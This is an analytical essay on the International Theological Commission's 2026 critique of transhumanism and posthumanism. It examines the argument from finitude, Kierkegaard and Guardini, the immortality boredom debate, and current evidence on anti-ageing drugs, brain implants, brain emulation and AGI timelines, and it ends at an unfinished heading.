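Benedict XVI (2009) argued in *Caritas in Veritate*, an encyclical on economic and social life, that a person's development suffers if that person claims to be solely responsible for what he or she becomes. Whole peoples go wrong in the same way, he wrote, when they expect technology to let humanity "re-create itself" (§68). He blamed a habit of asking many questions about how to do things and too few about why, which can make technology seem self-sufficient (§70). According to Vatican Radio's *A Synthesis of the New Encyclical, Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Paul VI had given the social question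 a worldwide dimension, and Benedict now called it "radically anthropological". He meant that disputes about justice and development had become disputes about what a human being is.

The word "solely" limits Benedict's objection. He did not deny that people shape themselves, and he regarded technical progress as a response to a calling from God. He objected to forgetting that everyone begins from something received. A transhumanist could agree with this, since Bostrom, who writes of a "half-baked beginning", also assumes that people start with a nature they did not make. Benedict and transhumanists disagree about whether that nature comes from a giver whose intentions matter.

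In *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Francis traced the trouble to a way of seeing the world that he called the technocratic paradigm. As the International Theological Commission summarises his account, a person under its influence treats the world as a formless object to possess, master and transform. Earlier generations also intervened in nature, he wrote, but they worked with the possibilities that things offered. People now try to extract everything they can from things, which leads them to believe in growth without limit (§106 of *Laudato si'*). Francis still saw beauty in some of technology's products, asking, "Who can deny the beauty of an aircraft or a skyscraper?" (§103).

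Earlier popes had mostly asked people to put technology to good use. If Francis is right, that may not be enough, because the paradigm has already shaped what people think of as a use. His main examples were ecological. The Commission extends his analysis to the body, which it says people now treat as "biological material" to remodel at will (§47). The extension is natural, but the paradigm provides no test for whether an intervention cooperates with the body or dominates it. A vaccine seems to fit the older way of intervening that Francis describes, because it works with a capacity the body already has. It is much harder to say whether a memory implant would cooperate with the brain or dominate it.

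Francis also prepared the Commission's task more directly in an address to the Pontifical Council for Culture on 18 November 2017. He took up the question in Psalm 8 of what human beings are that God should care for them, and answered from the Bible that they live in free and responsible relationships with creation, one another and God. But he added that the basic concepts of anthropology, the Church's account of the human being, were now often in doubt, partly because people knew more about the complexity of the human condition, and needed "further in-depth examination". The Commission quotes this near the start of the 2026 document (§4). A few months later, in the letter *Placuit Deo*, the doctrinal office made the comparison with ancient Gnosticism that the Commission would also use.

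### Dignity and artificial intelligence, 2024 and 2025

*Dignitas infinita*, issued by the doctrinal office in April 2024, teaches that human worth does not depend on ability. People grow by exercising their capacities, it says, but someone who cannot exercise them still has "a complete and inalienable dignity" (§9). If so, neither having an enhancement nor going without one changes a person's dignity. This rules out treating enhanced people as worth more than others, though it does not make enhancement itself wrong.

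The declaration also addressed changes that adults make to their own bodies, which the texts on genetics had barely discussed. It judged that sex-change interventions, as a rule, risk threatening the dignity a person has from conception, but it allowed treatment for abnormalities of the genitals (§60). This exception is consistent with the distinction between curing and altering that the Commission had made in 2004.

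The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence, on 28 January 2025. The note compares AI with human intelligence, which it describes as a gift and an essential part of the image of God in people (§1). In the article *Humans and AI*, Kowalczyk (2025), a Jesuit at the Gregorian University in Rome, discussed the note together with transhumanism and human enhancement.

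The Commission cites *Antiqua et Nova* in seven of its notes. One accompanies its mention of the search for a "superhuman" (§23) and refers to note 9 of *Antiqua et Nova*. The other six concern AI, digital media and religion online.

### What the Commission took over and what it added

The Commission surveys earlier teaching in §§25–30, with one paragraph each on the council, Paul VI, John Paul II, Benedict XVI, Francis and Leo XIV. It draws from them a common view that technology is good, that its purpose is to serve the whole human being, and that it becomes dangerous when people forget that purpose. The quotations from Leo, all from his first months as pope in 2025, apply this view to digital technology and AI. He welcomed their potential and insisted that nobody use human creativity to undermine the dignity of others (§30).

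The survey omits the two texts that had dealt most directly with remaking human beings, *Dignitas Personae* (2008) and *Communion and Stewardship*. None of the document's 200 notes cites *Dignitas Personae*. Several cite *Communion and Stewardship*, but only for its general account of the human person and never for its pages on genetic engineering. Yet *Dignitas Personae* contains close parallels to the criticisms made in 2026. Its remark about rejecting finite human life corresponds to the "resentment" of §57. Its concerns about favoured qualities and about who would decide reappear in §59, and its phrase about the Creator's place closely resembles one in §50.

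The omission weakens the Commission's case with Catholic readers. They could dismiss §§57–60 as the opinion of theologians, but an instruction in which the doctrinal office asks for their assent is harder to dismiss. The instruction offers only limited support, however, because the office was judging genetic engineering and did not rule there on brain implants, performance drugs or uploading.

The most obvious addition in 2026 is that the Commission names two movements, transhumanism and posthumanism, as its opponents. Paul VI had argued against materialism and Francis against the technocratic paradigm, neither of which is an organized movement. The Commission cites the two movements' books and says that its document focuses on engaging with these movements (§§13–15). It treats them as systems of thought that promote a new anthropology and express popular hopes and fears about technology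 most clearly (§54). This makes the critique easier to check, because readers can compare it with what Bostrom or Braidotti wrote.

The Commission also presents identity as a new theme (§11). It explains in a note that its earlier documents rarely used the word, and then mostly about Christ or the Trinity, or in a loose general sense. This is not quite accurate, since in 2004 the Commission wrote of a person's "genetic identity" and of the "real identity" that therapy might release. But the meaning has changed. In 2004 identity was chiefly something given, which engineers might damage or doctors might restore. The 2026 document adds that each person also has to work it out, through free choices and in relation to God and other people.

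The broader subject of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" has made the Commission less exact about particular techniques. The Commission's 2004 document explained when a surgeon may remove an organ and why one kind of gene therapy might be acceptable. "Quo vadis, humanitas?" offers only the general rule of balance in §55 and does not apply the older principle of totality and integrity to the implants and drugs it lists.

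## March 2026: the argument from finitude

The International Theological Commission begins its case against transhumanism and posthumanism with human finitude. Before defining either movement, it describes the situation of any creature that knows it is limited (§13). This description involves no technology, and the Commission regards the tensions in it as common to people of every period. It then presents the two movements as bad ways of handling that situation (§§14–16).

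### The argument step by step

The Commission does not number its premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. People are finite, and they are the only creatures on earth who know it, so they have to face the fact (§13).
2. Anyone who knows that something is finite must at least be able to conceive of its opposite. Even people who are convinced that nothing infinite exists have the idea of it (§13).
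3. Because people know that they are finite, they "ardently desire to transcend all that is finite", and they cannot find fulfilment in their finite condition (§13).
4. Four responses are open to them. They can absolutize finitude, which seems to mean treating the limited world as all there is. They can try to escape into "a fictitious infinity". They can try to come to terms with finitude. Or they can live in the tension between finite and infinite, hoping for a fulfilment that they receive as a gift (§13).
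5. Those who absolutize finitude or flee from it are in despair, because they try to end the tension by getting rid of one side (§13).
6. Transhumanism and posthumanism are influential new forms of these attempts (§§13–15).
7. Nobody can resolve the tension by replacing or suppressing the human being. It reaches fulfilment in Christ (§16).

The step from 2 to 3 is less secure than it looks, because someone can have an idea of something without wanting it. A person can understand what an infinite series is, for example, without longing for one. The Commission relies on experience here, and later quotes Augustine's line that human hearts are restless until they rest in God (§138). Many people will recognise this restlessness, but some will honestly say they have never felt it.

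A longing does not prove that anything exists to satisfy it, and the Commission does not claim that it does. Step 7 rests on Christian faith. An unbeliever could accept the first three steps and conclude that people want something they will never get.

### Kierkegaard's two kinds of despair

Step 5 comes from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whom the Commission cites in a note to §13. In *The Sickness Unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard described the self as a synthesis of infinitude and finitude that has the task of becoming itself. Finitude limits the self and infinitude expands it, chiefly through imagination. A healthy self imagines what it might become, then returns to its actual circumstances and acts there. Kierkegaard thought people could do this only through a relationship with God. He called the failure to become oneself despair, and held that people can be in despair without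 knowing it.

One kind, the despair of infinitude, comes from a lack of finitude. People get lost in imagination and never come back. Kierkegaard mentions a person who feels for mankind in the abstract but for nobody in particular, and another who learns more and more without knowing himself any better. The will can go wrong in the same way, when someone makes vast resolutions but neglects the tiny part of the task he could do today.

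The despair of finitude is harder to spot. A man succeeds in business, wins esteem and becomes "a number, a cipher in the crowd", and nobody sees anything wrong with him. According to a review of the book in The Nation (2023), people with too much finitude lose themselves in trivial things, while those with too much infinitude lose touch with the world. The reviewer adds that few lives are in balance, so despair is for Kierkegaard the usual condition.

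The Commission's first two responses correspond closely to these two kinds of despair, and its fourth to Kierkegaard's cure. But Kierkegaard diagnosed individuals, including religious ones, whereas the Commission applies the diagnosis to schools of thought. This is harder to establish because people can hold the same opinion for different reasons. Someone may support research on ageing for the same reasons others support research on cancer.

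A few pages after the passage that the Commission cites, Kierkegaard describes the despair of possibility, which resembles the Commission's picture of transhumanism more closely. More and more seems possible to a person and nothing becomes actual, until "the self runs away from itself". He writes that such people lack "the power to obey, to submit to the necessary in oneself", which he also calls one's limit. The Commission would have done better to cite this passage, since it complains that transhumanists recognise no such limit.

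### Are there only four responses?

The third response, coming to terms with finitude, fits neither part of Kierkegaard's pair, and the Commission lists it without discussing it. The Commission calls the first two responses despair and recommends the fourth. Elsewhere it warns against resigning oneself to every limitation (§1) and against the resigned advice to "move forward" with no goal in view (§70). It may have the third response in mind in these passages.

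However, people can come to terms with finitude without being resigned in that sense. Someone might judge that a limited life of work and affection is good, sometimes long for more, and not be much troubled by the longing. Kierkegaard could reply that this person is in despair and hasn't noticed. That would save his theory, but then no amount of evident contentment could count against it. Unless the Commission accepts that consequence, its case against the alternatives to Christian hope leaves out the position that many thoughtful unbelievers would say they hold.

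The list may also be incomplete. The Commission introduces it as "several options" but goes on to treat "the four possibilities" as evidence about human beings in general. Many Buddhists try to extinguish the craving itself, which is not obviously any of the four. Plenty of people have no general attitude to finitude. They fight one disease, put up with another, and deal with life's limits as they arise. Most doctors work this way, and arguably many transhumanists do too.

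### Presumption and escapism

The Commission defines transhumanists as people who want to shape their own evolution, to the point of redesigning the human being (§14). Their goal is "immanent immortality", or endless life within this world. The Commission therefore interprets transhumanism as "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant".

In Catholic moral theology, presumption is one of two sins against hope, along with despair. One form of it is expecting to save oneself without God's help. Naivety and arrogance are separate charges. Transhumanists are naive if the technology will not do what they expect, and a working treatment for ageing would partly answer that charge. It would not answer the charge of arrogance, which concerns where people look for fulfilment.

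The Commission says only that transhumanism "can be interpreted" in this way, which is a claim about what the movement expresses, not about what its members feel. Max More's denial that transhumanists act from terror of death is therefore evidence against the interpretation but doesn't refute it. The Commission does not discuss his denial.

Posthumanists in the strict sense doubt that any human form deserves to be preserved. The Commission interprets this as escapism that starts from "a radical devaluation of the human" (§15). In a note, it concedes that some versions of transhumanism aim at a "posthuman ideal" and so overlap with posthumanism, citing Bostrom's FAQ as its example.

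In *Transhumanism, Posthumanism, and the Catholic Church*, Malapi-Nelson (2019) drew a friendlier conclusion from the contrast between the two movements, suggesting that the Church might find an ally in transhumanism because transhumanists already defend "the human". The Commission agrees that transhumanists keep humanity at the centre, but finds the same desire for self-sufficiency in transhumanism.

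Braidotti and Wolfe both accept death and bodily vulnerability as part of life, so "escapism" describes them poorly. Braidotti also complains that Europeans long treated women and colonised peoples as less than fully human, a complaint that is hard to read as a radical devaluation of the human.

In a passage on encounters with strangers, the Commission comes close to Wolfe's claim that the human subject has no self-contained core. It writes that "no one is master in their own house", because otherness has been present in each person from the beginning (§81). The Commission infers from this that people should be hospitable, but it still holds that each person has a lasting identity before God, a belief that Wolfe's argument does not support.

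The charge could make better sense in two ways. The Commission may mean people who want a successor to humanity. It writes elsewhere that the transhumanist dream, in its posthumanist form, "even imagines an evolutionary leap" (§41), and someone who hopes for that leap could well be called an escapist. But Braidotti and Wolfe do not hope for it. Alternatively, the Commission could have accused Braidotti of Kierkegaard's other despair, losing oneself in something larger, since she finds consolation in a life that goes on impersonally through other creatures. This would fit the "radical pessimism" that the Commission later attributes to posthumanism (§97). It would also make her an example of absolutizing finitude, which is nearly the opposite of escaping it.

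### Guardini and the four tensions

The Commission turns to Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher, for an alternative to both kinds of despair. In *Der Gegensatz* ("Opposition", 1925) he argued that living things exist in pairs of opposites that need each other. He distinguished these from contradictions, such as good and evil, between which a person has to choose. Pope Francis took up the idea, wrote of "bipolar tensions", and derived from it the maxim that "unity is greater than conflict".

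The Commission rejects two ways of dealing with what it calls "polar tensions" (§132). Monism reduces one pole to the other, for example by explaining the mind away as mere matter, while dualism keeps both but sets them against each other. The Commission instead proposes a unity at a higher level, where "limits are integrated, not denied" (§131). In its view, people usually live these tensions badly because of sin (§129), but Christ makes it possible to live them well.

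| Pair | The tension | Where the Commission finds its unity |
|---|---|---|
| Material and spiritual | The body is essential to who a person is, but the evolution of matter cannot fully explain a person (§§134–135). | The resurrection of the body (§153) |
| Man and woman | Each comes to self-knowledge through the other. Sexual difference is a gift to receive and not a property to manage (§136). | Equal dignity in a "unity of the two"; risen bodies keep their sex (§154) |
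| Individual and community | People are social by nature, yet each has a value and rights of his or her own (§137). | The Eucharist and the communion of saints, where belonging does not absorb the person (§155) |
| Finite and infinite | People are limited, yet open to the whole of reality and to God (§138). | Knowing that one is loved as a limited being, and hoping for a fullness beyond imagining (§152) |

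The Commission concludes that the two movements "presume to oversimplify the tensions" and that their project is therefore dehumanising (§128). If living between these poles is part of being human, then removing a pole takes away part of our humanity. This inference is sound as far as it goes, but the Commission never goes through the four pairs to show which pole each movement removes.

The charge is clearest for finite and infinite, where the Commission thinks transhumanists refuse the finite. The charge also has some support for individual and community, since the Commission describes the transhumanist dream as individualistic (§58). It has much less support for man and woman, because §136 criticises a tendency to ignore or replace sexual difference but does not attribute that tendency to either movement.

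The scheme also has no measure of how much limitation the finite pole requires. Anaesthetics and vaccines removed limits that earlier generations had thought inseparable from human life, yet the people who benefited remained finite. Without such a measure, the Commission cannot show that a given enhancement abolishes the pole rather than shifting the point at which people meet it. Guardini's philosophy does not supply one, and perhaps no philosophy could.

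### A longer life and an infinite one

If medicine cured ageing completely, people would still die from accidents, violence and infections. If their yearly risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000, roughly what a young adult in a rich country faces now, their chance of surviving *n* years would be (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ. The median lifespan would be about 1,400 years, and about 0.7 per cent of people would reach 10,000. If all eight billion people now alive faced this risk, the expected number of survivors would drop below one after about 46,000 years.

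If the yearly risk were lower, people would live longer, but everyone would still die eventually. At 1 in 20,000, the median would be nearly 14,000 years. Some people would live for ever only if the risk kept falling fast enough. For instance, if it began at 1 in 2,000 and halved every century, the yearly risks over the whole of the future would add up to about 10 per cent, and about nine people in ten would never die. No known technology could achieve this, and physics may rule it out. Even these people would have lived only a finite number of years on any given day.

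The Commission makes a similar point about experience in general, denying that people can reach the infinite by accumulating limited experiences (§138). It also uses the phrase "bad infinity" (§68), a term associated with the German philosopher Hegel, who applied it to a series that always has a next member and so never gets beyond finite things. The Commission uses it to describe a digital culture in which people retrieve data from every period into an endless present and lose any sense of where time is leading, but the term also fits a life extended without end. In the Commission's view, people long for a fullness, and someone with 1,400 years to live is no closer to it than someone with 80.

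A transhumanist who wants only more time can accept all of this. They want another century for the same reasons most people want another year, and they are not seeking infinity, real or fictitious. The cautious wording of the Transhumanist Declaration fits this attitude well.

The Commission could answer that such modest wishes add up to a wish never to die, since someone who wants another century at 80 will presumably want another at 180. That may be true, but it is equally true of a healthy woman of 80 who hopes to see another spring, and few people would call her presumptuous.

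Wanting a longer life therefore amounts to fleeing finitude only when people expect something from the extra years that they cannot provide, such as satisfying the longing described in §13 or sparing them from ever facing death. Kurzweil's promise that people will "live as long as we want" encourages that expectation. But a patient who held it and a patient who did not might ask for the same treatment. The argument from finitude gives both patients a reason to examine their hopes, but it does not give a doctor a reason to refuse either of them.

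### Williams, Fischer and the boredom argument

The best-known secular case against immortality rests on a different argument. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people would be wrong to want immortality even if they could have it. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, whom an elixir has kept alive for some three centuries. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, she has lost interest in everything she once cared about and turns down a second dose that would give her another three hundred years. If Williams was right, his argument also counts against wanting only a longer life. At a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, about 86 per cent of people would survive another three hundred years.

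Williams relied on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, as the wish to bring up a child might. The wish for a good dinner usually does not, because people have it on the assumption that they will be alive anyway. Given enough time, Williams thought, people whose character stayed the same would use up their categorical desires and become bored. If their character changed enough to supply new ones, they would have little reason now to look forward to that life as their own. M. G. Piety's essay *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) presents this as a dilemma for religion too, since the immortality believers hope for will either bore them terribly or go to someone they would not recognise as themselves.

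The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. People want to do some things only once, but they can return to good food, music or sex indefinitely. According to a summary by the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer saw no reason why these pleasures should ever run out if people spaced them sensibly. He also thought that Williams set the standard too high by requiring that boredom in an endless life be unthinkable. As Burley (2009) reports the objection, nobody demands this of an ordinary life before calling it worthwhile.

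Other replies concern the desires themselves. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) describes a scientist who wants to understand the universe and might never finish. It also mentions the suggestion that people could forget they had satisfied a desire and so pursue it again. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people, such as the wish that one's child enjoy a treat. Someone with many desires of the second kind presumably depends less on new experiences.

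These replies show that endless life need not be boring, but not that most people would avoid boredom. Whether someone did would depend a good deal on the person. The philosopher Stephen Cave, who debated Fischer in *Should You Choose to Live Forever?* (2023), thinks that true immortality, in which one could never die, would certainly be bad, and that a greatly extended life probably would be too. One criticism made on the podcast Mortality Matters is that Fischer falls back on defending "medical" immortality, roughly a life without ageing or disease, whenever the objections to true immortality become too strong. This is only a small problem for transhumanists, since a life without ageing is most of what they propose.

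The Commission argues that no quantity of finite goods is what people finally want. This argument does not depend on a very long life becoming boring, so it would not be affected if Fischer were right and a life of 10,000 years stayed delightful to the end. Williams, by contrast, is a good example of the third response in §13, because he had no religious hope and came to terms with death by arguing that the alternative was worse.

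The Commission could hardly have borrowed his argument in any case, since it hopes for eternal life. *In Defence of Inactivity* (Hill, 2018) discusses the "Boredom Problem" as an objection to heaven. Many theologians now answer it with a "dynamic" heaven, in which the blessed go on developing for ever. Hill argues that a "static" heaven, in which they do not, answers the problem better. The Commission's phrase "a fullness that we cannot even imagine" (§152) seems closer to the static view, since people who already have fullness would not need new experiences.

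## March 2026: the argument that limitless progress is an illusion

The argument from finitude would hold even if medicine let people live for thousands of years. The International Theological Commission also has more practical doubts about technology, which people often summarize as the claim that limitless progress is an illusion. The Commission doesn't use that exact wording, but it writes of an "illusion" about human freedom in a paragraph on the environment (§34) and of the "dreams and illusions" of transhumanism and posthumanism in one on personal identity (§116). The summary combines three claims, about facts, norms and purposes, and evidence against one may not affect the others.

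### Facts, norms and purposes

The Commission implies, more than it states, the factual claim that technology will not deliver what its enthusiasts promise. It calls the transhumanist quest for endless life "utopian" (§14) and grants that the transformation transhumanists want may seem "a remote possibility" (§63), though that paragraph is mainly about diverting resources from people in need. Its one piece of evidence is that the Covid-19 pandemic weakened confidence in unlimited progress. But that is a fact about public opinion, and the pandemic is an awkward example because companies produced effective vaccines in under a year.

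The Commission also has a reason not to insist on the factual claim. It warns that people with the tools for immortality might split off from everyone else (§59), and there would be no reason to fear that split if the tools could never work.

The claim about norms comes from §34. The Commission describes people who live among artificial things, from preserved food to plastic and concrete. It argues that in such a world technological potential directs development instead of nature "with its laws and limitations", because technology's resources seem unlimited. People then come to see nature as something to correct to increase output. The Commission's examples are forests cleared for intensive farming, uncontrolled building, and mining for the materials in devices. This is close to what Francis called the technocratic paradigm. The illusion here is the belief that human freedom, equipped with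 technology, is the only proper guide to dealing with the world, which could be false even if every device worked perfectly.

An obvious objection is that nature's limits include smallpox and the death of infants, which nobody wants as a guide. The Commission partially answers this in a note to §11, which describes human nature as an inner principle that inclines a being towards its fulfilment, not as something fixed. On this view, people are guided by the ends of their nature, and a doctor who cures a disease follows nature by helping the body do what bodies are for. People who think bodies have no purpose will reject this, and even those who think they have one may disagree about whether a life of 150 years fits it.

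The Commission argues that people multiply means without asking what purposes they serve. It points out that anyone who calls a change "development" is judging it by some ideal (§22), and it wants that ideal stated openly. It attributes to both transhumanism and posthumanism the slogan that "everything that technology can do must be done to improve the human condition" (§54). Following that slogan requires first knowing what counts as an improvement. The Commission therefore wants people to ask less about how to go beyond human limits and more about what makes a life "authentically human" (§56). It suspects that the search for a superhuman condition may otherwise end in a "subhuman" one (§23).

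The Commission gives no source for the slogan, and few transhumanists would endorse it. The Transhumanist Declaration devotes several articles to risk, and Bostrom has a theory of what makes a posthuman life worth wanting. The criticism better fits the race to build artificial general intelligence, since the Commission thinks developers sometimes pursue that goal without enough caution (§41).

Of the three claims, only the factual one can be tested by trials and measurements. A pill that stopped ageing would refute it but not the other two.

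### Ageing

No trial has yet shown that a drug lengthens the lives of healthy people. The PEARL trial, which reported in 2025, was one of the few to look for related benefits. It tested rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system and extends the lives of mice. Adults aged 50 to 85 took 5 or 10 milligrams a week or a placebo for 48 weeks, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. Among the 114 people who finished, there was no significant difference between groups in the main measure, fat around the internal organs. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial was too small and too short to detect an effect on lifespan.

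TAME, a proposed American trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would enrol 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for about six years. Even that many people might be too few to show whether the drug lengthens life. If 2 per cent of such people die each year and the drug cuts this rate by a tenth, about 171 of the 1,500 people on the placebo would die within six years, against about 155 of the 1,500 on the drug. The gap of 16 deaths is slightly smaller than one standard deviation of the difference (about 17), so chance alone would often produce it. The trial would therefore count new cases of diseases such as cancer and dementia as well as deaths.

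Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, but if an AI model found a promising drug in 2027 and a six-year trial began at once, the result would not arrive until 2033. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. Kurzweil's dates look very unlikely unless simulations can replace most trials, though none of this shows that ageing is incurable.

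### Brain–computer interfaces

Implants that read brain activity have progressed much faster, at least for people who have lost an ability. Casey Harrell lost his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In the BrainGate clinical trial, surgeons placed electrodes in a part of his brain that controls speaking. When he tries to speak, software translates the activity into words and a computer voices them. According to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026), he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. When his doctors described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, the system used 256 electrodes and got about 97 per cent of his words right, at around 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 for a healthy English speaker.

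Elon Musk's company Neuralink is also trying to restore lost abilities. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with quadriplegia, severe speech impairment and severe vision loss. In November 2026 American regulators let the company begin LINK, the first pivotal US trial of an implanted brain–computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company bases its application to sell a product. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's earlier work, that the company has not said how many will join LINK, and that the implant remains experimental. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that participants will have severe paralysis from ALS and that researchers will follow them for 24 months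 after surgery.

Machines can usefully connect to human brains, but these trials test whether an implant can restore some of the function lost to illness or injury. They provide almost no evidence about whether one could make a healthy person more capable, which Kurzweil predicts will happen in the late 2030s.

### Copying a brain

Uploading a mind depends on brain emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain by any method, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there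 was none.

Uploading requires a destructive scan. Technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Researchers also have to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet captured every signal from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

In the best-known recent result, the company Eon Systems ran a model of a fruit fly's brain inside a simulated body in March 2026. The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walked and groomed itself with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". The model has no rules for changing its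 connections with experience, so the fly cannot form memories, and a human upload with the same defect would be no use to anyone hoping to live on.

Brain maps are quickly getting larger. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

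Cost may matter as much as scale. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the price of mapping one neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. That projection depends on automating the checks people now make on computer tracings of neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracings would cost another $7–21 billion.

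Scientists no longer dismiss the goal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that full emulations are three to eight years away for a zebrafish or fly and "a few decades" away for a human. The McGovern Institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reports that mapping the mouse brain alone may take another 10 to 15 years.

Stanford University announced a project that sounds quicker on 2 November 2026. Its researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). These scans cannot distinguish single neurons, so the "digital twin" would be a simulation in the strict sense.

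The Commission's doubts are therefore reasonable for people who are already old and hope to be uploaded, but much less secure for a child born in 2026. Even if an emulation were perfect, it would still be unclear whether the person had survived. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately set that question aside.

John Paul II asked whether progress makes people better, and none of these technologies has yet been tested by that standard. Di Ceglie (2025), in *Transhumanism vs. Theistic Ethics*, argues that three limits ("technological ignorance", "technological passivity" and "technological easiness") make moral enhancement by technology unlikely, and that Christian ethics has no corresponding limits.

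### Artificial general intelligence

The Commission's argument is weaker on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It describes AGI as a future technology that could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence", thanks to computing speeds that quantum processors will make possible (§38). It also calls the goal "still far off" (§41).

The remark about quantum processors was doubtful even in 2025, when the members voted on the text. Quantum computers promise big gains only on certain kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers, and the leading AI models run on conventional chips. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used one of those models, Anthropic's Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

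Some prominent forecasts now put artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a few years away. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Both men have a stake in the technology, and two opinions can't show what the field as a whole expects. Evidence on the other side comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

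The forecast that AGI is "still far off" is therefore now too disputed to be a safe assumption. The Commission partly hedges by adding that AGI may be "a distant dream or an imminent innovation" (§41). Its main worries do not depend on when AGI arrives, though they become more pressing if it comes soon. It fears that people will let their own abilities weaken and then ask AI to manage problems that AI has caused (§38). It also objects to a kind of knowledge that lacks a body, an upbringing and moral responsibility (§41). The uncertainty about timing does weaken the suggestion that believers in rapid progress are simply naive.

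### The test for enhancement and Jonas's principle

The Commission's one rule for a device that does work is that any improvement must keep a balance "between what is technically possible and what is humanly sensible" (§55).

The rule works better as a limit than as a balance. Being able to do something never justifies doing it, and the good of the human being has to remain the aim. The image of a balance is slightly misleading because technical possibility only determines which options exist and is not a good to weigh against good sense. The Commission gives "humanly sensible" some content elsewhere by objecting to changes that begin from resentment of human life as it is (§57) and to those that develop some sides of a person at the expense of others (§62).

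The Commission also quotes a principle from Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979. Jonas thought that earlier ethics had dealt mostly with people living at the same time, whereas modern technology could harm those not yet born. He therefore proposed a new duty, modelled on Kant's categorical imperative, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of an authentically human life on earth" (§58). He also put this negatively, forbidding actions that destroy the future possibility of such a life. Where humanity itself was at stake, he wanted people to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones, since people may gamble with their own lives but not with everybody's.

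The Commission complains that some "hyper-technological theories" seem to challenge this principle, but does not say which. Bostrom can hardly be the target if the principle means only that humanity should survive, because he has written at length about preventing extinction. Transhumanists can accept the principle unless the word "authentically" excludes people with implants or very long lives. If it does, anyone who uses the principle against enhancement is assuming the point in dispute.

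### One implant, two people

Harrell's implant easily passes the Commission's test. It is not even an enhancement under §55's definition, because it brings him towards normal ability, not beyond it. It also lets him converse again, and the Commission holds that people become themselves through relationships (§119).

Suppose a healthy lawyer asks for the same electrodes so that she can dictate silently and consult an AI model during a hearing. At the speeds reported in 2024 she would gain nothing, since she can already speak several times faster, and brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection. A doctor could refuse her on those grounds alone. Those grounds would not apply to a later version that was safe and ten times faster than speech.

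The test still settles a few points. The lawyer cannot justify the operation merely by showing that a surgeon can perform it. If she wants it because she despises her ordinary mind, she has reason to reconsider. A law firm that required implants for employment would be putting performance ahead of the good of its staff. But if she wants to serve her clients better, and the implant does not harm her friendships or her patience, nothing in §55 clearly forbids it. The Commission leaves three questions to judgement: how large a gain is sensible, who should decide, and when one skill has begun to displace a person's other qualities.

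Defining enhancement as what goes beyond "normal or average" also causes problems. Half of all people have a memory below the median, and most of them are not ill. A drug that raised them to the median would not count as enhancement, but the same drug would count if someone already at the median took it. Harrell's treatment could also become an enhancement without further surgery, if a software update let him speak languages he had never learned.

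The older principle of totality and integrity would support a firmer answer, because a surgeon has little reason to sacrifice any part of a healthy brain. But that answer also weakens as the surgery becomes safer.

### The reversal test

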